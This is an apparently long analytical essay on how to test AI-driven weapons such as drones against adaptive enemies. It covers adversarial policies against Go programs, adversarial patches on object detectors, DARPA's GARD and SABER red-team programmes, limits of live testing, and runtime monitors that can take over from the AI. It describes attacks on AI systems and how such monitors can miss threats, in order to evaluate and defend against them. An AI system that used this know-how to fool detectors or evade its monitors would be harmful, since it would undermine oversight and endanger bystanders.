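The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 percent of games against the retrained program won only 4 percent when the program took 4,096 look-ahead steps. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. But in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

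A drone that beats every opponent it met in training may have learned only how to beat those opponents. Officials should therefore give more credit to a test in which a separate team trains new opponents against the final, frozen version than to the developer's own results.

### Drones, aircraft and cameras

A battlefield offers an attacker many more options than Go, which has fixed rules. In August 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfighting contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. KataGo's record suggests that beating a person is weak evidence of how a system would do against an opponent trained to beat it. The US military is now also using AI opponents to challenge people. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports on planned wargames in which troops face an AI-controlled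 adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups.

Recent research suggests that the weaknesses found in games are common. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reviews attacks on systems trained by reinforcement learning and finds "broad and persistent vulnerability", even in some that researchers had hardened against attack. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting drone controllers, cites work in which retraining against a learned attacker reduced the attacker's success but didn't eliminate it.

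Hardening can also have a drawback. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) tested drones that had to avoid obstacles while an attacker altered the data they received. Drones trained against attacks had a steadier safety record but planned less efficient routes, which could expose them to other kinds of attack, according to the paper. A longer route, for instance, would give an enemy more time to shoot.

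Most of this research is also limited to one attacker and one victim. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained third parties in a multi-player setting to make the victim fail. An existing defence worked in a one-on-one contest, but only if the defender already knew about the attacker. A drone over a town will meet civilians, friendly troops and other drones, so an enemy may be able to affect it through something it doesn't treat as hostile.

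Cameras have a similar problem. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that software has optimised to fool an object detector. Researchers showed that these patches can work in newly taken photographs and video. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later tested them against software that detects objects in overhead images, as the drone's does, in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) still describes them as a significant threat to real applications.

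How bad the threat looks depends on which attack the testers use. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports how accurately a detector performed on scenes from a driving simulator, using a standard score from 0 to 1. The detector scored 0.76 without an attack. One type of patch reduced this only to 0.68, but another reduced it to 0.54. The second patch also increased false detections from about 4 per image to 22, which for the drone would be like seeing many launchers in an empty field. The test set was small, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but testers who had tried only the first patch would have thought the detector fairly secure.

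### GARD and SABER

Armory is a public test platform that came out of GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a DARPA research programme. When DARPA (2019) announced GARD, it said existing defences protected AI only against specific attacks that researchers had defined in advance. DARPA's *GARD* sets the goal of defences that work against broad categories of attack.

GARD produced useful tools, including Armory, a software toolbox for attacking and defending AI models, and a collection of images for studying physical patches. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office and was winding the programme down. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said the programme had also built state-of-the-art defences. That is a modest claim, since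 new attacks have beaten many earlier defences. The public tools may be more valuable than the defences, because anyone can use them to attack new defences.

DARPA's later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), will test these attacks outside the laboratory. DARPA's *SABER* says that researchers have mostly tested them under "relatively pristine control" and that the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. The programme will pay a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. The red team can combine printed patches, hacking and electronic warfare, and attack anything from the sensors to the training data.

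Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, laid out the plan as the programme's manager. The red team first tries to slow down or stop a vehicle as it crosses rough ground, then tries to make drones fail their missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 ÷ (θ*ₚP* + θ*ₜT* + θ*꜀C*)

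Here *P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the θs are weights that sum to one. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 kilometres per hour to 8, so that *P* is 0.4, while *T* and *C* are both 0.6. If performance has a weight of one half and the other two a quarter each, *R* is 2. Halving the cost would raise *R* by about 18 percent, to 2.35. DARPA wants the red team to be 20 percent above its starting level by the third experiment.

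The formula is sensible because it gives credit for attacks that an enemy has the resources to carry out. But it measures how good the red team is, and a high score doesn't show how many weaknesses remain in the vehicle.

SABER will also compare levels of access, from full knowledge of the AI to almost none, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This could show how much an enemy gains by capturing a weapon. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the operational test office is one of the programme's partners. The results may therefore influence how the Pentagon tests weapons.

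In February 2026, DARPA announced a $3.9 million SABER contract with the defence company BAE Systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) adds that more contracts may follow. No results appear to be public yet. Much of the work is secret, and participants need DARPA's approval to publish, so outsiders may never see the most useful findings.

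### What a failed search proves

When a trained opponent beats a weapon in simulation, it proves that the simulated weapon has a weakness. If the opponent loses, either the weapon has no weakness that the simulated enemy can exploit or the training wasn't good enough to find one.

Game theorists measure a player's weakness by its exploitability, which is how much worse it does than a perfect player when each faces the opponent best able to beat it. In symbols, the exploitability of a strategy π is

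*v*\* − *v*(π, *b*(π))

where *v*\* is the result a perfect player can guarantee and *v*(π, *b*(π)) is the result of playing π against its best possible opponent, *b*(π). Finding that opponent means examining the whole game, which is impossible for Go, with its roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, therefore train an opponent to stand in for the best one. A trained opponent can do no better than the best one, so its score gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

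The bound can be well below the true value. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on simple poker players whose exact weakness they could calculate. Against a player that always calls (matches every bet), the trained opponent won only 69 percent of what the best possible opponent would have won, while an older method that uses a poker rule of thumb won 99 percent. Against a player that acted at random, the trained opponent won 99 percent and the older method won only 65 percent.

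If a trained opponent lowers a drone's success rate to 70 percent, a better one might lower it to 10 percent. Testers should therefore use several kinds of search, although similar results from all of them wouldn't prove that the testers had found the worst case.

*Keep on Going* (2025), a paper about humanoid robots, warns that when the two sides are trained together, the attacker may stop improving, and the robot then learns to resist only a weak attacker. The paper tries to avoid this by also rewarding the attacker for making the robot fail in unsafe ways. Without some such measure, the two sides may appear to have reached a stable balance when the attacker has only stopped improving.

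Testers can check a search by planting a weakness in a copy of the software and seeing whether the search finds it. If it misses the planted weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist. Testers can also record how much effort a successful attack takes. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring a player's strength by the amount of training an attacker needs to beat it, since a player that only a very clever opponent can beat is better than one that always resigns. For a weapon, however, computing effort is a poor guide to the enemy's costs, because a countermeasure that takes a million simulated flights to discover may need only a few strips of cloth.

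### What the simulator allows

A trained opponent searches only among the actions and physical effects that its simulator provides. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that people can't write enough defence scenarios by hand and that software should search for them. But the search it describes draws on adjustable models of threats and faults that engineers must first build.

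A trained opponent makes much better use of the threat list, but it doesn't reduce *q*, the share of engagements that involve unlisted threats. Testers can reduce *q* by giving the opponent more freedom, for example by letting it cover a launcher with any material in any shape. Training might then reveal the effect of cloth even if no one had thought of it. This is an advantage over a scripted enemy, but the result is useful only if the simulator models cloth, shadows and the camera accurately enough.

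Giving the simulated opponent more freedom also turns up more false weaknesses, because a search will exploit an error in the simulator as readily as a weakness in the weapon. If the simulated terrain has a gap in a hillside, for instance, the opponent may learn to jam the drone through the hill. Sofia and colleagues say that engineers need ways to judge when a simulated failure is likely to happen in reality.

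Engineers need to test the cause of a failure as well as the particular settings that produced it. Suppose they test the 100-second jammer on a range and the drone navigates correctly. They might dismiss the failure as a simulator error. But the real receiver may take 30 seconds to recover after jamming, so that the signal was missing for 130 seconds and the software accepted its return. A 70-second jammer would then cause the same failure that the search found.

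### How many tries a real enemy gets

Unlike most enemies, a simulated opponent can replay the same flight thousands of times, see each result immediately and lose nothing when an idea fails. A launcher crew may see one drone a week and never learn why it missed. On this view, tests against simulated opponents overstate the danger, and it would be a mistake to refuse approval over every weakness they find.

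The difference largely disappears if the enemy captures a working drone. Suppose one in every 1,000 ideas would defeat it. Crews along the front trying 50 new ideas a week would have an even chance of finding one that works after about 14 weeks. With a copy of the drone's software and a decent simulator, one computer could make the same number of tries in about 35 hours. The enemy would first have to extract the software, which encryption can make difficult.

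Less complete access may also help an attacker. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* describes how an attacker could imitate a drone's decision-making by studying the unencrypted position reports that some aircraft broadcast. An attack drone is unlikely to broadcast its position, but an enemy could film it. An enemy could also train against a similar system, though this may not work well. Without further training, the ring attack that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won only 6.1 percent of games against one other strong Go program and 3.5 percent against another.

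An army can judge a weakness partly by how hard it is to exploit. A weakness that requires complete knowledge of the software and perfect timing may be tolerable in a weapon meant for a few secret missions. If crews could stumble on it by accident, it should delay approval. In a long war the enemy will get many more tries, and RAND, a US research organisation, argues that the side that reacts faster to failures gains the advantage.

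### Training across many rough simulations

Developers can also try to make the weapon less dependent on any one simulation. In a method called domain randomisation, they train the software in thousands of rough simulators that differ in lighting, wind, sensor noise and so on, instead of building a single very accurate one. They hope that a system that has coped with enough variety will handle the real world as it would one more variation.

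DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, says that training in highly detailed simulations can take months or even years. Training in rough simulations is faster, and each error in them matters less because the software can't rely on it.

Developers can combine varied training conditions with a simulated opponent. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains an aircraft's controller and a disruptive adversary in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. The paper argues that training with random disturbances takes a great deal of data to produce a robust controller, and that training against an adversary also helps the controller handle disturbances outside the training set. The adversary represents errors in the aircraft model, so the method mainly addresses the ordinary gap between simulation and reality.

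Against an enemy, varied training could raise *r*, the drone's success rate against threats that nobody listed. If developers train the camera software on launchers with random colours, patterns and missing parts, many of the training pictures will lack the straight shadow of the launch tube, so the software can't depend on it. The cloth would then fail to hide the launcher, even though no developer had thought of cloth.

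But this works only if the variations happen to remove whatever the software relies on. If developers change the colour and weather in every picture but leave the shadow intact, the shadow becomes an even more useful cue. Random variety is also weak protection against an enemy who chooses tactics to exploit the software's weaknesses, as the simulated runner's losses to the trained blocker showed.

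An army therefore shouldn't trust a weapon more just because its developers ran many simulations. It can ask a team that hasn't seen the training pictures to invent new disguises for the launchers and test the drone against them. If the drone still finds the launchers, the army has some evidence about *r*, although the team may be less inventive than the enemy.

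## Whether live testing escapes the same limit

Defenders of simulation can reply that the objection applies to every test done before a war, so it's unfair to hold enemy adaptation against simulation in particular. On a test range, too, the drone meets only threats that somebody chose beforehand, and the enemy can adapt just as easily after a live trial. Excalibur and JDAM had been fired live for years before Russian jamming made them less accurate.

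The reply is right that live trials are limited too, but that is no reason to trust simulation more. If both methods omit threats, the army should be less sure of its drone. It also matters whether they omit the same threats. Suppose 10 percent of wartime engagements involve a threat missing from the simulation and 20 percent involve one missing from the live trials. If the two gaps are independent, only 2 percent of engagements involve a threat missing from both. If the live trials lack every threat that the simulation lacks, the figure is 10 percent, and the trials have covered none of the simulation's gaps.

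### Why test ranges miss threats

Live testing and simulation have overlapping gaps because engineers build range surrogates and simulated threats from much the same intelligence. A radar frequency that analysts never recorded will probably be missing from both.

Ranges also lack equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2024 reported that no US range had enough emitters and surrogates, or enough variety among them, to reproduce the jammers that a major power would use against radars, satellite navigation and data links. Most of the radar emulators on ranges and in laboratories sent out the right signals but lacked the processing that a real radar uses to interpret echoes and resist jamming. Testers can use such an emulator to check whether an aircraft detects the radar, but not whether jamming would make the radar lose track of the aircraft.

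Aviation rules sometimes limit how often testers can jam and spoof GPS, or prevent them from doing so on several ranges at once. Safety rules stop the Navy from flying target missiles straight at a crewed ship, so it uses an old, remote-controlled destroyer for close-range trials. In torpedo tests, the unarmed weapon normally passes above or below the submarine, so nobody observes the final approach and impact. The Navy also uses American countermeasures in these tests. Foreign ones work differently, so a torpedo that ignores an American decoy might still chase a foreign one.

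Testers also have reason to hold back in open-air trials because opponents can watch. The US Air Force keeps some tests and exercises inside simulators for this reason, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'*. A realistic live trial of a secret jamming technique could give the enemy an early start on a countermeasure.

The latest official account, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2025, still calls for more, and more varied, emitters and jammer surrogates. It warns that modern weapons, American and foreign, can reach far beyond the airspace over the ranges. It also calls for dummy vehicles with the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use, which would have been useful for testing the launcher-hunting drone. Simulation was short of threats too, as recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models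 that the intelligence agencies had validated.

The office argues for test funding, so it has an incentive to emphasise shortages. But its reports on individual weapons describe the same shortages in detail, including some that prevented the office from reaching a full verdict.

### The F-15 electronic warfare suite

One such case is EPAWSS, a system that warns F-15 crews of enemy radars, locates the radars, and jams them or releases decoys. The Air Force ran operational tests on it from July 2023 to January 2024. DOT&E's *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)* reports that the system was effective "in the environment in which it was tested". Its performance in modern combat was unknown because the means to test it under those conditions were lacking.

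The Air Force tested the suite's radar warnings in an Ohio laboratory, amid realistic background signals, and its jamming in a California laboratory against two closed-loop simulators. Crews then flew F-15s over Florida and Nevada, where other American fighters played the enemy. The flights produced enough data to judge how well the suite located radars and whether missions succeeded overall, but not enough to judge its jamming, because the ranges had too few realistic threats and the Air Force had not collected comparison data without the suite. It could have collected that data. Without it, even if nine in ten F-15s survived with the jammer on, testers could not tell how many would have survived with it off.

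The limited jamming results from the ground and from the air were inconsistent, and DOT&E called the jamming "potentially effective". Live testing has a limit, because more flights on the same ranges could have made the favourable part of the verdict more certain but would have revealed little about modern combat.

The Air Force nevertheless approved full-rate production in early 2025 and gave Boeing a $615.8 million contract to install the suite. DOT&E had recommended a fuller evaluation of the jamming during follow-on tests of the F-15EX, the newest version of the aircraft. But the only large exercise that testers observed in fiscal 2025 was too unrealistic for them to use the data, according to DOT&E's *F-15EX Eagle II*. So by the time of that report, the follow-on tests had produced no evidence that the jamming was effective.

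### Countermeasures in missile defence tests

Missile defence has a similar problem. An attacker can add decoys or jammers to its missiles, and defenders have only a few minutes to pick out the warhead. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2025 found too little variety of realistic countermeasures in flight tests, in ground tests that connect real hardware to simulated attacks, and in detailed simulations. The tests were also limited in the size of the attacks and the kinds of electronic warfare they included. The fiscal 2024 edition had reported the same limits. The system that protects the US homeland has shown that it can stop a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures".

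Some of this is a matter of choice, because the Missile Defense Agency, which develops most of the system, often designs a flight test to demonstrate a new capability rather than to resemble an attack. Time is also a constraint, since a new threat model can take several years to develop. DOT&E recommends targets whose features testers can vary quickly and methodically, so they don't have to wait for an exact copy of each foreign missile. Such targets would cover many variations of known countermeasures, but someone would still have to decide which features to make adjustable.

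Unrealistic flight tests also weaken the simulations. When an interceptor hits a missile, for example, the debris can confuse the sensors that are tracking other targets. Engineers haven't had enough flights against realistic targets to validate their models of this debris. More simulations therefore can't make up for poor live trials, because an army needs good live trials to find out whether its simulations are accurate.

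### What real physics adds

A simulation includes dust on a camera lens only if a programmer has modelled it. On a test range, dust, heat, vibration and stray reflections affect the drone whether or not anyone anticipated them. A live trial can therefore reveal problems nobody was looking for, such as a receiver that needs 30 seconds to recover after jamming.

Live firings can also produce clear failures that officials have to explain, whatever a weapon's record in simulation. In fiscal 2025 the US Navy fired its new AARGM-ER, a missile that homes in on radars, in three tests against simulated air defences in California. Only one succeeded, FlightGlobal reported.

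Live trials are few, however, and the small sample can outweigh their realism. Suppose the range reproduces more of the enemy's options than the simulation does, so that *q*, the share of engagements involving an untested threat, is 5 percent for the range and 10 percent for the simulation. Twenty live flights without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the drone succeeds at least 86 percent of the time against the threats on the range. The overall guarantee is then 0.95 × 86 percent, or about 82 percent. The 10,000 simulated flights without a failure gave a guarantee of almost 90 percent, and the army would need 56 live flights without a failure to exceed it.

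This comparison favors simulation because it assumes that simulated threats behave like real ones. Testers need live flights to check that assumption, but once they have checked it, a live result does not automatically deserve more weight than a simulated one.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Live trials can also include human opponents who are free to improvise. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge, a $250 million US military experiment in the summer of 2002. It combined real troops with computer-simulated forces and involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The American side, Blue, had equipment projected for 2007 and later. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing side, Red, in a conflict set in the Gulf.

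Van Riper concluded that Blue was about to attack and decided to strike first. As Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge*, Red fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Blue's defences and sank 19 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier. Red had kept its plans from Blue's eavesdroppers by using couriers for sensitive messages and signalling to aircraft with lights.

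None of this required exotic equipment. Blue lost the fleet even though an intelligence summary written for the exercise had noted signs that Red was practising simultaneous missile strikes on a valuable American ship.

The controllers refloated most of the ships and continued the exercise under tighter rules. They forbade Red to shoot at Blue's transport aircraft and told it to put its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. They also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. Revised night-time rules let only Blue's ground forces start a fight. Van Riper gave up command after six days. When Blue later lacked the strength to attack four disputed islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender.

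Van Riper told Zenko that the whole exercise was "a sham". He set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. He wrote that the controllers had allowed only four ship losses because Blue needed the rest of its ships to continue. In his view, Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy after 29 July, so its later successes were poor evidence for the concepts under test.

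In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), General Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command and had chosen Van Riper for the role, said that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were a training exercise. The transport aircraft for the live landings were available for only 36 hours. Kernan said that in a real war he would have waited for chemical contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but the schedule allowed neither.

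Kernan also questioned the sinking itself. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match them. That put the fleet within sight of the shore, although it would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The models of the ships' self-defence systems had also been attacking civilian traffic, so the controllers had switched them off.

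These faults make the 19 sinkings a poor estimate of wartime losses. Van Riper acknowledges in his report another fault that favoured Red: some of Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer reassessed the damage without hits from air-launched missiles and found that this would have saved only one ship, a cruiser. But the reassessment did not correct for the fleet's position or the missing self-defence systems.

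The evidence on the later stages favours Van Riper. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome in advance, but Zenko quotes his command's own final report as saying that "the end state was scripted". Refloating the ships was defensible, because thousands of troops would otherwise have had nothing to do, and Zenko told The Spokesman-Review that the command was entitled to do it if the rest of the game required it. Preventing Red from surprising Blue again was more damaging.

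The fleet that sank in Millennium Challenge existed only in a computer, although the exercise is often taken as an argument for realism. Blue was surprised because a human opponent was free to act, and the opponent lost that freedom largely because live forces were taking part. Kernan said he would prefer to test such concepts mainly in simulation, where the players can stop, reset and try again. A human enemy may therefore have more freedom in a simulator, as the enemy pilots did in the F-35's, than on a range with a timetable.

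### Marines against an autonomous sensor

A live test range is better than a simulation when opponents need to use ordinary objects in ways that nobody has modelled. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a test of a sensor that detects people. The sensor came from Squad X, a DARPA programme to help infantry squads understand what is around them, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Engineers spent six days with a group of Marines, training the system to detect people. They then placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it without being detected.

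WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) reports that Marines easily evaded a sensor. According to Business Insider, two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked behind fir branches.

The engineers would have learned very little about this weakness from a simulation full of people walking upright. A trained opponent might have discovered somersaults if its simulated body could perform them, but it could not have hidden under a box unless someone had modelled one. The Marines were not limited to what someone had modelled, and after six days with the system they may have had some idea of how it detected people.

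The story concerns one experimental sensor on one day, so it does not show how often such tricks work. But it suggests that a team inventing disguises for the launchers should first watch the drone for several days, as the Marines did with the sensor.

### The search for Ukraine-like test sites

Even testers willing to run live trials against electronic warfare may have nowhere to run them. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, took five firms to a range in Alaska for four days of trials against simulated jamming. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Several at first struggled to follow their routes or track targets. Jamming caused some of these problems and immature technology the rest, but several companies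 had made progress by the end.

That summer the unit also set up a task force, the Range Strike Group, to find out why such trials are so hard to arrange. Any test that interferes with GPS or communications needs approval under the rules of the Pentagon and the federal aviation and communications regulators. In July 2025 the group was still defining the problem and had not yet made recommendations. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 still listed jammer surrogates and airspace among the Pentagon's needs.

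Better test sites would help developers find weaknesses that a competent enemy already knows how to exploit. But even a range that perfectly copied the jamming in Ukraine would reproduce only what Russian crews had done so far. Testers would have to keep changing the range and let the jammer operators try their own ideas.

### Combat as a test

Combat shows how a system performs against the real enemy rather than a surrogate. In fiscal 2025, when US forces helped defend Israel against Iranian missiles, the Missile Defense Agency extensively analyzed real engagements. DOT&E called the analysis "highly valuable" for assessing the system, improving its software and deciding what to add to future tests.

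Combat is a poorly controlled experiment, though. An army can't repeat an engagement with only the jamming changed, and it may never learn why a weapon missed. The enemy decides which threats the weapon faces and may save its best ones for a more important battle. Success against Iranian missiles is also limited evidence that a weapon would work against a stronger power's countermeasures.

Even good records may not reach the people who judge the weapon. The Patriot air defence system has helped to protect Ukraine from Russian attacks, but DOT&E cannot assess how well the system performed because it has no access to the US Army's data. When developers change a weapon in response to combat, the earlier results apply to the old version. DOT&E says such updates to THAAD, another missile defence system, still need operational testing.

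Testing weapons in combat is ethically difficult because other people bear the consequences of failure. If a missile is already heading for a city, firing an unproven interceptor is easy to justify when there is nothing better. Using an unproven attack drone is harder to justify because the army can usually choose another weapon or call off the attack. If it launches the drone to find out whether the software can tell launchers from lorries, the lorry drivers bear much of the risk, and they never agreed to take part. Troops who are short of weapons may reasonably accept the risk of an unproven drone for themselves, but not on behalf of civilians.

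A weapon's first approval has to come before anyone uses it in a war, so that approval can't rest on evidence from combat. Combat can only add evidence about a weapon that an army already has good reason to use.

### Which threats each method can reveal

The table compares what simulation and live trials can show before a weapon's first use. It assumes competent testers and a reasonable budget.

| Type of threat | Simulation | Live trial |
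|---|---|---|
| Known radars and missiles in large numbers | Yes, if the models are accurate | Rarely, because ranges have too few surrogates |
| Strong jamming or spoofing over a wide area | Yes, if the radio model is accurate | Only where regulators allow it |
| An enemy exploiting a physical effect that nobody modelled | No | Yes, if the trial happens to produce the effect |
| New tactics with known equipment | Yes, with a human or trained opponent | Yes, if the opponent has enough freedom and time |
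| Improvised disguises | Only with materials and shapes that the simulator can represent | Yes, if people on the range think of them |
| A radar mode that the enemy has kept secret | Only if testers guess it | Only if testers guess it and a surrogate can reproduce it |
| A device that works on a principle unknown to the testers | No | No |

Guessing is more promising for some secrets than for others. Testers can cover a radar's hidden frequencies by trying every frequency its antenna allows, but they have no comparable way to search for a device that enemy engineers will invent only after taking apart the first captured drone.

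## Updating the evidence and limiting the approval after fielding

Tests before a war can't include devices the enemy invents during it. Defenders of simulation can accept this and still argue for giving simulated results substantial weight, because approval doesn't have to be permanent. An army can approve a drone against the threats it knows about, watch how the drone performs, and renew or withdraw the approval as the enemy changes. Simulated results then support the much narrower claim that the drone works now. The army also has to show that it can repair the drone quickly when it stops working.

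This reply works well for some claims about a weapon and badly for others. How well it works depends largely on how long repairs take and what the drone does in the meantime.

### From the first failure to a repaired drone

Suppose launcher crews start hanging cloth from their launch tubes. The army first has to notice that its drones' hit rate is falling. Analysts then look for the cause, perhaps in video the drones sent back before they flew past their targets. Engineers add cloth to the simulation, and developers retrain the software on pictures of covered tubes. Testers check the new version, and units at the front load it onto their drones.

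The testers have to check more than the cloth, because a repair can introduce new errors. Software that has learned to accept a tube with a blurred edge may also accept a lorry carrying pipes. Repeating every earlier test on a range would take weeks, but 10,000 simulated three-minute flights take 500 hours on one computer, or five hours on a hundred. Testers can also train a new opponent against the revised version, in case the repair has introduced a weakness they hadn't thought to check for.

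### How long the drone stays exposed

Let *A* be the number of days between one effective countermeasure and the next, and *R* the number of days the army takes to respond to each. As long as *R* is less than *A*, the drone is exposed for a fraction

*R* ÷ *A*

of the time. If *A* is 60 days, a response time of 20 days leaves the drone exposed for a third of the time, and a response time of 45 days leaves it exposed for three quarters. If *R* is as long as *A* or longer, each new countermeasure arrives before the army has dealt with the last one, and the drone is always exposed. Since weapons in Ukraine have lost effectiveness within anything from weeks to several months, 60 days is a plausible figure for a drone in daily use.

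Suppose the drone hits 90 percent of launchers when the enemy has no effective countermeasure and 20 percent when it has one. The average hit rate is about 67 percent with a 20-day response and 37.5 percent with a 45-day response. For an army that takes 45 days, raising the drone's normal hit rate from 90 to 99 percent would add only about 2 percentage points to the average, while responding a week sooner would add about 8. That army should probably fund faster repairs before a better drone.

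The formula is pessimistic in assuming that every launcher crew adopts a countermeasure on the same day. It also treats *A* as fixed. An enemy may start looking for a new countermeasure only when the old one stops working. If the search takes *S* days, each cycle lasts *R* + *S* days, and the drone is exposed *R* ÷ (*R* + *S*) of the time. If *S* is 60, a 45-day response leaves the drone exposed 43 percent of the time instead of 75. But an enemy with several countermeasures in reserve can introduce the next one as soon as the army has dealt with the last. *S* is then close to zero, and the drone is exposed almost all the time, however fast the army responds.

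An average over time is a reasonable way to judge the drone's effectiveness but a bad way to judge its harm to bystanders. If cloth makes the drone miss for 20 days, the army wastes some drones, but if a new decoy makes it attack lorries for that long, drivers die, and a repair on the twenty-first day can't undo those deaths. Provisional approval is therefore much easier to defend for the claim that the drone hits launchers than for the claim that it doesn't attack anything else.

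### Which steps simulation shortens

The table shows the steps three imaginary armies take in response to the cloth. The first army retests only with live flights, while the second retests mostly in simulation. The third also retests mostly in simulation, and it gets detailed data back from every flight.

| Step | Live retesting | Simulated retesting | Simulated retesting and flight data |
|---|---|---|---|
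| Notice the falling hit rate | 12 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| Find the cause | 6 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| Add cloth to the simulation | – | 3 days | 3 days |
| Change the software | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Retest | 19 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Send the new version to the front | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Total response time | 45 days | 33 days | 20 days |
| Share of time exposed, if *A* is 60 days | 75% | 55% | 33% |

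Simulation saves the second army 12 days, a substantial gain. But even if modelling and retesting took no time, this army would still need 26 days, mostly to notice and understand the problem, and more computers don't help with either step.

Armies are slow to notice a new countermeasure because usually only a few enemy units use it at first. If one launcher in ten has cloth, the drone's overall hit rate falls only from 90 to 83 percent. Analysts who accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm need about 130 flights for an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, which takes 12 days at 11 flights a day. With video of every approach, they might recognise the problem after a handful of misses. But armies want autonomous drones partly for places where jamming cuts the radio link, and video from those places may never arrive. Most flights also end with the drone destroying itself, so nobody can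 recover its records.

Some threats also take far longer to model than cloth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accelerate Weapons Testing Or … Fail?* (2023) quotes Guertin, who then headed the operational test office, as saying that accurately simulating threats "often takes three to five years". These threats include complicated systems such as new radars, and engineers may not have the intelligence they need to model them. If the enemy fields a new radar that takes three years to model, the army can't wait. It has to use a rough model or a surrogate, or stop sending drones where the radar operates. Guertin also wanted testers to be willing to discard a simulation that had diverged substantially from the real world and return to live trials. A new countermeasure may well be the first sign that a simulation has diverged that far.

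### Monitors that can take over

Until the repair arrives, the army needs safeguards against threats that nobody has identified. One is runtime assurance, in which a simple program monitors the complicated software during flight and takes over if the weapon leaves the conditions in which it is known to be safe. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this program as a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to guide the system to a safe state.

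The drone's monitor might check every second whether the satellite position roughly agrees with the motion sensors, whether the drone is inside its permitted area, and whether the battery can still get it home. If any check fails, the monitor disarms the warhead and hands control to a basic autopilot, which flies the drone back. The monitor doesn't have to identify the cause. With only a few hundred lines of code, it is also much easier to verify than a neural network with millions of adjustable values. Developers can retrain the network without rewriting the monitor, which should shorten later retesting.

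The monitor can act only on what it measures, though. If the drone dives on a plywood launcher, its position, height and battery level are all normal, so the monitor lets it continue. Developers could require a high confidence score from the camera software before an attack, but a good decoy may also produce a high score. Runtime assurance is better at keeping the drone out of the wrong district than at stopping it from attacking a decoy. It also does little to raise the hit rate, since a drone that turns back safely has not destroyed a launcher.

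The guidebook lists drawbacks including extra complexity, extra computing during flight and the work of verifying the monitor itself. It also calls defining the safety boundary a significant challenge. The boundary for a steep dive, for instance, depends on the combination of speed, height, wind and remaining battery charge. If developers set it too tightly, the monitor will abandon good flights. Suppose each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. A ten-minute flight has 600 checks, so if the false alarms are independent, about 6 percent of flights will turn back unnecessarily. A looser boundary reduces false alarms but lets the drone go further wrong before the monitor reacts.

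### When the enemy triggers the fallback

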